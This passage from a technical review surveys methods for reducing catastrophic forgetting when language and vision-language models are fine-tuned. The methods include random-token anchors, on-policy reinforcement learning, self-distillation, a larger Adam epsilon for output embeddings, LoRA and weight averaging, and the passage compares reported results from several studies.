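4. At each training step, run the current model on 64 of the strings and add a penalty for departing from the saved summaries.

The strings are gibberish, but the original model still assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position, and those probabilities depend on its weights.

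Saving all of them would take about 800 gigabytes, because there are 2.6 million positions and around 152,000 possible tokens. Kumar and colleagues save an average instead. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the summary is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This takes 10.7 gigabytes for the 2-billion-weight model and 21.5 for the largest one they tested, with 8 billion. The penalty is

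λ × average of [w · (distance between the new and old average embeddings)²]

where w is a weight for each position.

The distance is small when probability moves between words with similar embeddings. Suppose "big" has the embedding (1, 0), "large" has (0.9, 0.1) and "blue" has (0, 1). Moving 0.2 of the probability from "big" to "large" gives a squared distance of 0.0008, while moving it from "big" to "blue" gives 0.08, a hundred times as much. KL divergence would be the same for both changes if "large" and "blue" started with the same probability.

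The weight w is the variance of the log-probabilities of the tokens the original model might produce. It is zero when one token is certain or when all are equally likely, and larger when there are a few plausible candidates among many unlikely ones. Kumar and colleagues intend it to identify the points where the model has more than one plausible next token, but it does so imperfectly, because two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each would also give a weight of zero.

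They tested both design choices by training the 2-billion-weight Qwen3-VL model on navigation:

| Penalty | Positions weighted | Change on worst benchmark | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Yes | −3.5% | 87.0 |
| KL divergence | Yes | −5.8% | 91.9 |
| Embedding distance | No | −11.6% | 88.1 |
| KL divergence | No | −14.5% | 84.2 |

The weighting seems to matter more than the embedding distance. However, each row is a single run, and Kumar and colleagues treat gaps under about 10 points on CountBenchQA as noise. Weighted KL on random tokens is a reasonable alternative, especially if the training software already computes KL.

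The random strings double the arithmetic in each training step, but measured time rose by only 11%, from 140 to 156 seconds, because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't generate answers, so its relative slowdown would probably be much larger.

### What the inputs have to reveal

Kumar and colleagues summarise the value of a set of anchors for a given ability in one number, the transfer coefficient:

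κ = largest possible value of (output change on the ability's inputs) / (output change on the anchors)

The maximum is over all directions in which training might move the weights. For small weight changes, the model's outputs on the ability's inputs change by at most κ times the anchor penalty. If some direction changes the ability without changing the outputs on the anchors, κ is infinite and the anchor penalty doesn't limit how much the ability can change.

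Return to the example where the source loss depends on 10a² + 0.1b², and compare three sets of anchors:

| Anchors | Penalty depends on | Ratio for a | Ratio for b | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the ability itself | 10a² + 0.1b² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random inputs | a² + b² | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Inputs from a different ability | b² | infinite | 0.1 | infinite |

Penalizing changes in the model's outputs preserves an ability best when the inputs come from that ability, and random inputs are ten times worse. Real inputs from a different ability can be useless, because the ability being preserved can change by any amount without raising the penalty.

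Kumar and colleagues prove that real inputs can beat random ones only by a limited factor (10 in this example), which can be calculated without data from the ability at risk. But if the real inputs miss an ability, there is no limit to how much worse they can do than random ones. This asymmetry is the main argument for random anchors, though the theory does not show that the factor is small in practice.

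In this example, the random anchors amount to a uniform weight penalty, which protected the source task poorly. In a deep network they can protect it better, because the inputs pass through the pretrained layers, and a change to an influential weight changes the outputs more. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly gibberish inputs activate the deeper layers, since the theory shows only that κ is finite there, and it could still be very large.

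Kumar and colleagues calculated κ exactly in their small network with ten known skills. A pool of real inputs covered six of them:

| Anchors | κ for the six covered skills | κ for the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 1.7 to 4.2 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Selected real inputs | 3.1 to 8.5 | 7.4 to 19.3 |

The ranking of skills by κ had a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking by lost accuracy, but this κ was computed from the directions in which training had actually moved the weights. When the directions were estimated before training, the correlation was about 0.64, so κ is less useful as a forecast.

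In a harder version, where each skill used only a few input directions and some overlapped strongly with the target, real inputs did better than random ones on covered skills but worse on the others. With unlimited anchors, the worst κ on covered skills was 5.8 for real inputs and 24.7 for random ones, while on the other skills it was 88 for real and 9.4 for random.

Random inputs have also failed in practice, giving no protection to Shin and colleagues' image classifiers. But in Kumar and colleagues' test on clothing and digits, they preserved 86.4% accuracy on clothing, almost the same as real images did. It is unclear which difference between the experiments explains the different results.

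### Results on Qwen3-VL

The main experiment trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on three tasks that Luo and colleagues had collected. It compared random tokens with a set of real images and questions covering science, everyday scenes, object recognition, charts and documents, and counting. Both sets had 1,280 anchors and used the same penalty. These are the changes on the worst of the ten benchmarks:

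| Model size | Target task | Random tokens | Real anchors | Target score, random | Target score, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Navigation | −3.5% | −14.1% | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| 2 billion | Medical images | −0.3% | −8.2% | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| 2 billion | Puzzles | −9.1% | −20.2% | 90.8 | 82.5 |
| 4 billion | Navigation | −0.1% | −0.1% | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| 4 billion | Medical images | −3.6% | −13.6% | 99.7 | 99.8 |
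| 4 billion | Puzzles | −5.5% | −11.5% | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| 8 billion | Navigation | −3.1% | −12.1% | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| 8 billion | Medical images | −1.8% | −3.5% | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| 8 billion | Puzzles | −4.4% | −7.1% | 93.0 | 90.3 |

Without anchors, models trained with the same algorithm (GSPO) lost between 3.4% and 53.2% on their worst benchmark. With random tokens as anchors, all nine losses were below 10%, and the target score fell little or not at all. This consistency is more convincing than any single result.

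The random anchors contain no images, yet they preserved visual abilities. The smallest model scored 82.5 on counting objects before it was trained on medical images. After training, it scored 58.5 without anchors and 87.2 with them. This makes sense if most of the damage is in how the language part of the model uses visual information. A model trained with plain GRPO still wrote fluent step-by-step answers, but when asked to count waterlilies, it listed the three in the picture and then a fourth that did not exist.

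Most of the results come from single runs. Kumar and colleagues repeated the navigation experiment on the smallest model with three random seeds, drawing new random strings each time. In the scores averaged across seeds, the largest drop was 3.8% with random tokens, 13.7% with real anchors and 27.1% with neither.

### How many anchors, and what kind of randomness

The advantage of random tokens depends on having enough of them. These are the worst drops after navigation training on the smallest model:

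| Number of anchors | Random tokens | Real anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | −14.6% | −9.3% |
| 640 | −8.6% | −25.5% |
| 1,280 | −3.5% | −14.1% |
| 2,560 | −3.3% | −13.3% |

Kumar and colleagues say the real anchors reach nearly their full benefit at 320 and then level off, but the worst drop was almost three times as large with 640 anchors as with 320. The larger set contains all of the smaller one, so the extra anchors should not have caused this increase. Variation between runs is a likely cause.

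The comparison also favours random strings because each one adds 2,048 tokens to the penalty, while a real anchor adds only 486 on average. When each method used about 0.65 million tokens, the worst drops were almost equal, at 14.6% for random tokens and 14.1% for real anchors. With about 1.3 million tokens each, random tokens did better, with a worst drop of 8.6% compared with 13.3% for real anchors, but the gap was smaller than in the table.

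A further test compared ways of choosing the random tokens. After 100 steps of training on medical images, counting accuracy had fallen by 14.1 points without anchors. It fell by 1.7 points with the standard method, which makes all tokens equally likely, and by 3.9 when tokens were drawn at their natural frequencies. With a compromise between these two methods, it fell by 21.8 points, more than without anchors. Kumar and colleagues' theory does not predict this. Either the choice of tokens matters in ways that nobody yet understands, or results vary a great deal between short runs. Both possibilities are reasons to check the outcome instead of relying on the theory's guarantee.

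On the six additional benchmarks, the worst drop was 7.4% with random tokens and 29.9% with real anchors. The larger figure comes from just one test, locating items on a computer screen, where the model trained with real anchors had started to reason step by step on 99.4% of the questions and sometimes ran out of space before answering. On the other five, the worst drop was 7.4% with random tokens and 6.5% with real anchors.

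### Other models and supervised fine-tuning

The same settings worked on two other image-and-text models trained on medical images. The worst drop shrank from 43.1% to 5.1% on InternVL3.5-1B and from 48.0% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 E2B, with no loss of target accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning did more damage, reducing the smallest Qwen3-VL model's counting accuracy from 82.5 to 17.5. Adding random anchors raised that to 66.9, while the target score fell from 95.1 to 92.5. Kumar and colleagues give the worst remaining loss as 9.1%, but by their own scores, the drop in counting accuracy from 82.5 to 66.9 is a loss of 18.9%.

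The evidence is weaker for text-only models. Kumar and colleagues trained four small text-only models by reinforcement learning, and the largest drop without anchors was only 7.2%. Anchors reduced that drop to 1.7%, and reduced the drops in two other runs from 6.2% to 1.5% and from 4.2% to 2.7%. These are small differences on noisy tests. No experiment covers supervised fine-tuning of a text-only model, which is how many people adapt language models.

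### What random anchors leave unprotected

Some forgetting comes from weight changes that the target task doesn't need, such as those caused by noisy gradients, and a penalty can remove these changes without affecting the target task. The rest comes from changes that the task does need. Kumar and colleagues prove that reducing this second kind of forgetting requires either having information about the ability at risk or giving up some of the improvement on the target task.

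Abilities close to the target task are therefore the most at risk of being forgotten. In one test without anchors, a text-only model learned arithmetic with redefined operators, and its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 25.5% to 13.8%. Random strings contain almost nothing that would teach the model when to use the ordinary operators and when to use the redefined ones.

For abilities like this, it makes sense to mix relevant inputs with random ones. If half the anchors are real and half random, κ is at most twice the smaller of the values it would have with only real anchors or only random ones. In the small network, using such a mixture preserved skills nearly as well as using random inputs alone, and the network learned the target better.

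There are also gaps in what the penalty can detect:

- Text anchors never pass through the part of the model that processes images. Kumar and colleagues suggest freezing that part or adding image anchors if the damage could start there.
- Different predictions can have the same average embedding. If three tokens had the embeddings −1, 0 and 1, certainty about the middle one would look the same as an even split between the other two.
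- The strings are 2,048 tokens long, so they protect behaviour later in a long document only indirectly.

Safety behaviour is a particular concern for chat models, and any protection the method gives to refusals is indirect because the random strings leave out the tokens that mark a user's request. Kumar and colleagues report that one text-only model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after reinforcement learning, but that run did not use anchors. The method also preserves the original model's bad behaviour along with the good, because it uses that model's outputs as its reference.

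The largest model tested has 8 billion weights, and the image-and-text models were trained for at most 600 steps. Nobody else appears to have published a replication or a critique by early December 2026. Kumar and colleagues also didn't compare random tokens with text generated by the original model, which also requires no source data and is supported by better evidence for language models. A user with access to the weights could make that comparison by applying the same penalty to both kinds of text.

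## Training on the new task in ways that disturb less

Replay, weight penalties and anchor inputs all add a term to the loss to keep the model close to its earlier version. Some remedies add no such term and instead change how the model learns the target task, through whose answers it trains on, how large its updates are, and which weights they change.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed answers, while on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, uses answers that the current model has just produced.

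Suppose a question has two correct answers. The original model gives answer A with probability 0.3, answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and makes the correct samples more likely. If it removes every wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all give answer B raises the probability of B to 1 and lowers that of A to 0.

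Both models are now always right, but one has changed much more. Measured as

KL = Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old),

the first has moved 0.92 nats from the original and the second 2.30. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong answers always gives the closest distribution that is never wrong. Its distance from the original is

−log(original probability of a correct answer),

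which here is −log 0.4, or 0.92. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent. That proof assumes that mixtures of possible models are themselves possible models, which isn't generally true of neural networks, so the case rests mainly on experiments.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

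Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They ran reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings each, and compared the models at equal performance on the new task. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no KL penalty. Scores on earlier abilities barely changed as the model learned with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

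Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry task to separate the effect of this from the effect of training on the model's own outputs. A method that sampled from the model and trained only on the correct samples did about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used fixed answers, including wrong ones to avoid, did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from using the model's own outputs.

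Supervised fine-tuning can do even better with the right target answers. In the small image classifier, where any even label counts as correct for an even digit, researchers calculated the labels that solved the task while changing the model's predictions the least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Nobody can calculate such labels for a language model, but the result suggests choosing target answers close to what the model would have written.

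In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They taught each model instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from either a 70-billion-weight Llama or the starting model itself. Both kinds caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused none that was noticeable.

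The starting model's own answers weren't enough, which is a little surprising. Those answers stay fixed while the model changes, so they are on-policy only at the beginning. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and it takes much less compute than generating them at every step. Someone who has a way to check answers but no reinforcement learning software could do this with ordinary fine-tuning tools.

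Chen and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty explained the result. Removing it made little difference, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions.

Their explanation conflicts with an old intuition that supervised fine-tuning should preserve old abilities better than reinforcement learning does. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to any example answer, so it tends to spread probability widely, which sounds safer than concentrating it on a few good answers, as reinforcement learning does. A simulation where the model was a single bell curve agreed with the intuition. By the time each method had learned the new behaviour, the supervised method had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour and the reinforcement-style method had lost 0.70. With two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one free to move, the supervised method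 still took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while the reinforcement-style method moved only the free curve. A language model that can already behave in many ways is presumably closer to the second case, although two bell curves are a very rough model of one.

### Where reinforcement learning still forgets

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made forgetting look mild by using old datasets, which a model may have met in pretraining, or by testing a single task. They trained Qwen3-VL on five image-and-text tasks released in 2025, one after another: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight model:

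| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Drop | Average on 11 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 | 64.3 |

The model clearly forgot under reinforcement learning (GRPO and GSPO), but much less than under supervised fine-tuning. The title *RL Forgets!* is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The KL penalty also helped on this model, although Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain in final accuracy across the three model sizes they tested. Their method, CPO, did best by a wide margin here, but had mixed results in the single-task tests by Kumar and colleagues.

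How severe the forgetting is may depend partly on how unfamiliar the task is, because on-policy training can find a nearby solution only if one exists. By the formula above, a model that starts out right 40% of the time has to move at least 0.92 nats to be always right, while one that starts at 2% has to move at least 3.9 nats.

The kind of model also affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mostly tested text-only models, and Kumar and colleagues also found that such models forgot little under reinforcement learning. The first two studies averaged results over benchmarks, which can hide large losses on individual ones.

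Models can forget even within the target task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems during GRPO training and finds that models lose the ability to solve some of them. Replaying the model's earlier successful answers better preserved the share of problems it could solve at least once in up to 128 attempts. This needs no source data because the model produces the answers during training.

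### Self-distillation from example answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many people have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to train on-policy from examples, called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). The same model serves as student and teacher:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
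2. The teacher sees the question and an expert's answer, with an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. At every token of the student's answer, the method compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so it improves slowly during training.

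The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct tool call 42% of the time without an example and 100% with one. The SDFT teacher's predictions were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. This shows that the student's target is close to the original model, but it doesn't measure how far from that model the student ends up.

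Models trained with SDFT learned tool use, chemistry and medical question answering better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, without a significant drop in their average score on six general benchmarks. When the researchers trained one model on the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began. They say that some forgetting remains with SDFT.

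SDFT also helped when the example answers lacked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers without written reasoning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by 9%.

SDFT needs a fairly capable model. On the chemistry task, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points with 7 billion and seven points with 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, which is given a text that the student doesn't have. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this. SDFT also works poorly for large changes of behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason in writing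 when it doesn't already.

*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar penalty with ordinary supervised training. The original model rewrites the target answers in its own style, and a second model merges the rewritten and original versions. During training, the original model is also given the merged answer and guides the student (the model being trained) on text the student has written. Across three small chat models and five subjects, instruction-following scores were 10.2% higher than after standard fine-tuning, and accuracy on the target subjects was 23.2% higher. The method recovered only part of the lost general ability.

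### When self-distillation forgets more

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, which is closely related to SDFT and whose teacher sees a correct solution or other feedback. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first. With a frozen teacher, it raised the competition mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the mathematics score had fallen to 34.4, and the tool use score had fallen to 9.9, below the original model's 48.9. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model's scores dropped close to zero after the third task and stayed there. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

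The results were more mixed after training on a single task. The score on logic puzzles started at 81.6. Training on mathematics lowered it to 74.5 with SDPO and to 80.8 with GRPO, while training on tool use raised it to 86.5 with SDPO but lowered it to 77.4 with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues explain the forgetting with the same theory that favours reinforcement learning. In the example with two correct answers, a teacher that has just been shown answer B will favour B, although A is also correct and the model originally preferred it. If the student ends up always giving B, it has moved 2.30 nats instead of the necessary 0.92. They prove that this excess is never negative and is zero only if matching the teacher happens to require the smallest possible change.

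This doesn't contradict the SDFT results, because SDFT's rival was supervised fine-tuning and SDPO's was reinforcement learning. Self-distillation could well fall between the two.

A simpler possible explanation for SDPO's forgetting is its higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues followed earlier work in training SDPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and GRPO at 10⁻⁶, and they ran both for the same number of steps. They found that SDPO changed the weights more, which they link to its denser feedback, but a learning rate ten times higher would also have that effect. Running both methods at the same rate would help to separate the two explanations.

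The kind of model is a more likely reason than the choice of tasks, since both studies used the same chemistry and tool-use collections. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models on mathematics problems with a teacher that saw the full solution, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% to 53.2%. When they switched off its written reasoning during training and back on for the test, it scored 59.0%.

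The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, but at 32,000 or more they lost that advantage or did worse than before. A teacher that has been given the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it assigns lower probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to stop checking its work. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

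SDFT's main tests fit this account because they used a chat model that doesn't reason at length. However, its one test on a reasoning model went well. Anyone using self-distillation on a reasoning model should therefore test it on hard problems with a generous limit on response length.

The teacher's update schedule is also worth checking. When Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics with the 5% moving teacher, the average score over five benchmarks was 65.3. Holding the teacher fixed for ten steps between updates raised the average to 71.8, about the same as the 71.9 from a teacher that never changed. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 72.9.

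### Learning rate

A lower learning rate is the easiest remedy to try. In the English-to-Spanish experiment by Marek and colleagues, it reduced forgetting but required many more steps. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning, forgetting also fell, but the model didn't reach the same target accuracy even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

The learning rate in pretraining also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models at different rates until they reached the same English loss, and those pretrained at higher rates forgot less when they later learned Spanish. High rates tend to lead to flatter regions of the loss, where the same change to the weights raises the loss less. Only the developer can choose the pretraining rate, but the result means that two models with equal scores may forget different amounts when fine-tuned.

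### Tokens missing from the new data

Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that the way Adam rescales gradients causes much of the forgetting when the new data use different vocabulary from the old.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Every token in its vocabulary has a matching list of weights, called its output embedding, and the token's score is h multiplied by that list, entry by entry, and summed. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss for token t's output embedding is

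(probability of t − 1) · h if t is the next token,

(probability of t) · h if it isn't.

Suppose someone trains an English model on Korean text. The token for "harvest" never comes next, so every position lowers its score a little. The gradient is tiny because the model already gives "harvest" a low probability there, but no position raises the score to offset the decrease.

Adam makes these tiny gradients count. It changes each weight by

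learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient always has the same value g, then m is g and √v is the size of g. The two nearly cancel, leaving a step of almost the full learning rate however small g is. These are the resulting steps as a share of the learning rate:

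| Size of a steady gradient | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100% | 99% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 0.1% |

With the usual ε, a weight moves almost as far as one whose gradient is 100,000 times larger. The output embeddings of English words therefore drift steadily during Korean training, even though their gradients are tiny, and English predictions get worse. Input embeddings, which represent the tokens the model reads, don't drift this way because the embedding of a token that never appears gets no gradient.

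Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time to find which ones caused the forgetting. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings, without harming the learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings, or the few weights with equally small gradients in the rest of the model, made almost no difference.

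Their remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. In most training software this means giving those weights their own optimiser settings. It needs no source data and no extra computing. They tested it on eight models from four families, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, training each on 40 million tokens of Korean. Forgetting is the average rise in loss on English text and code:

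| Model | Usual ε | Larger ε | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 nats | 0.373 nats | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

The reductions ranged from 39.4% to 67.9% in seven of the eight models, and all seven learned Korean at least as well as before. A larger ε can't help when the learning rate is too high, as the eighth model, Pythia-160M, shows. At the learning rate that was best for Korean, its source loss rose by 3.1 nats, and a larger ε increased the loss further. At a tenth of that rate, the loss rose by 1.4 nats, and the larger ε removed 73% of the rise.

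The Pythia-410M figure at the low end of the range is also less reliable than it looks. It is an average of three runs, but over six runs the reduction was 32.7% and the model learned 7% less Korean, because two of the runs went badly.

The mechanism suggests a warning sign that anyone can compute before training. Split a sample of source text into tokens, and find the share of positions where the next token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, this share and the resulting forgetting were:

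| New data | Share of source text with rare tokens | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 nats |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 |

The share correctly ranked the three datasets by how much forgetting they caused, both for this model and for two others. It doesn't predict how large the forgetting will be, as the jump from code to Korean shows, and it can't be used to rank different models. Three datasets are also a small test. But the count takes only minutes, and public text can replace the source sample, as it did for the models whose pretraining data is secret.

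If the share is low, the larger ε will probably do little. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on English instructions, the larger ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions. With English data, the damage was mostly in the rest of the model, where the same weights hold old and new abilities. Raising ε for those weights removed more of the forgetting, but in one of two tests the model also learned less.

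The remedy works well together with replay. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1% replay removed 27.7% of the forgetting, the larger ε removed 69.5%, and the two together removed 79.8%. If each removed its usual share of whatever the other left, we would expect

1 − (1 − 0.277) × (1 − 0.695) = 78%.

On OLMo-2-1B the combination removed 74.4%, more than the 64.8% that the same calculation gives.

Nearly all of these results measure loss on text. The one check on benchmarks used a smaller ε, mathematics data and 1% replay. Nobody has tested whether the method preserves a chat model's refusals, and it applies only to optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, as Adam does.

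### Low-rank adapters

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

new matrix = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The low rank limits the update to at most 16 independent directions, but those directions can still harm the source task, and the update can still be large.

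The evidence on whether LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. A 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues is titled *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 205-million-weight model on mathematics and concluded that LoRA "learns less and forgets more". *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites several other reports of forgetting with LoRA. In Owodunni and Kumar's experiments, LoRA protected Llama's English but not its Spanish.

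Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Marek and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for every method, but LoRA often works best at a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. In the Korean experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Han and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and LoRA's best rate was ten times higher. At those rates, LoRA forgot 12% less than full fine-tuning and learned 27% less Korean.

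Most of that protection came from freezing the output embeddings, as LoRA usually does, rather than from low rank. Freezing them prevents the drift on missing tokens. When Han and colleagues trained them alongside the adapter, forgetting rose from 0.12 nats to 2.82. Raising ε for the output embeddings removed 91% of the forgetting in that run. Anyone who trains the output embeddings with an adapter, for instance after adding tokens for a new language, should raise ε for them or give them a much lower learning rate.

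Low rank does help at high learning rates. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, full fine-tuning at LoRA's learning rate raised the source loss by 5.13 nats even with the output embeddings frozen, while LoRA raised it by 0.06. LoRA is a reasonable choice for saving memory, and it may reduce the harm from a learning rate that is set too high, but it is still necessary to measure forgetting.

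### Averaging old and new weights

After fine-tuning, a user can move the weights part of the way back:

merged weights = (1 − s) × old weights + s × new weights

In the two-weight example, fine-tuning moved the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which raised the source loss to 1.26 and lowered the target loss from 0.5 to 0. With s = ½, the merged weights are (0.25, 0.25). The source loss is then 0.32 and the target loss is 0.125, so averaging removes three quarters of the forgetting and keeps three quarters of the gain. This happens because the first steps away from the old weights do little harm and the last steps towards the target add little benefit. Joint training still does far better in this example, with a source loss of 0.041.

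Wang and colleagues tried s = ½ on the model trained on mathematics with SDPO. Its score on graduate-level science, which had fallen from 62.9 to 58.7, recovered to 62.3. Its score on logic puzzles, which had fallen from 81.6 to 74.5, recovered only to 76.4. In a second version, they kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix before merging. This raised the logic score to 79.4 but lowered the competition mathematics score from 56.4 to 50.2, still well above the original 32.7.

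Averaging requires no further training, so a user can try several values of s and test each one.

Undoing only the harmful part of the change is hard. Han and colleagues tried to remove the shared drift from the output embeddings of missing tokens after training, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Other changes to the same embeddings had partly compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone left those changes with nothing to offset. Averaging all the weights shrinks the drift and the compensating changes together, which may be why it works better, though Han and colleagues found that it still loses some of what the model has learned.
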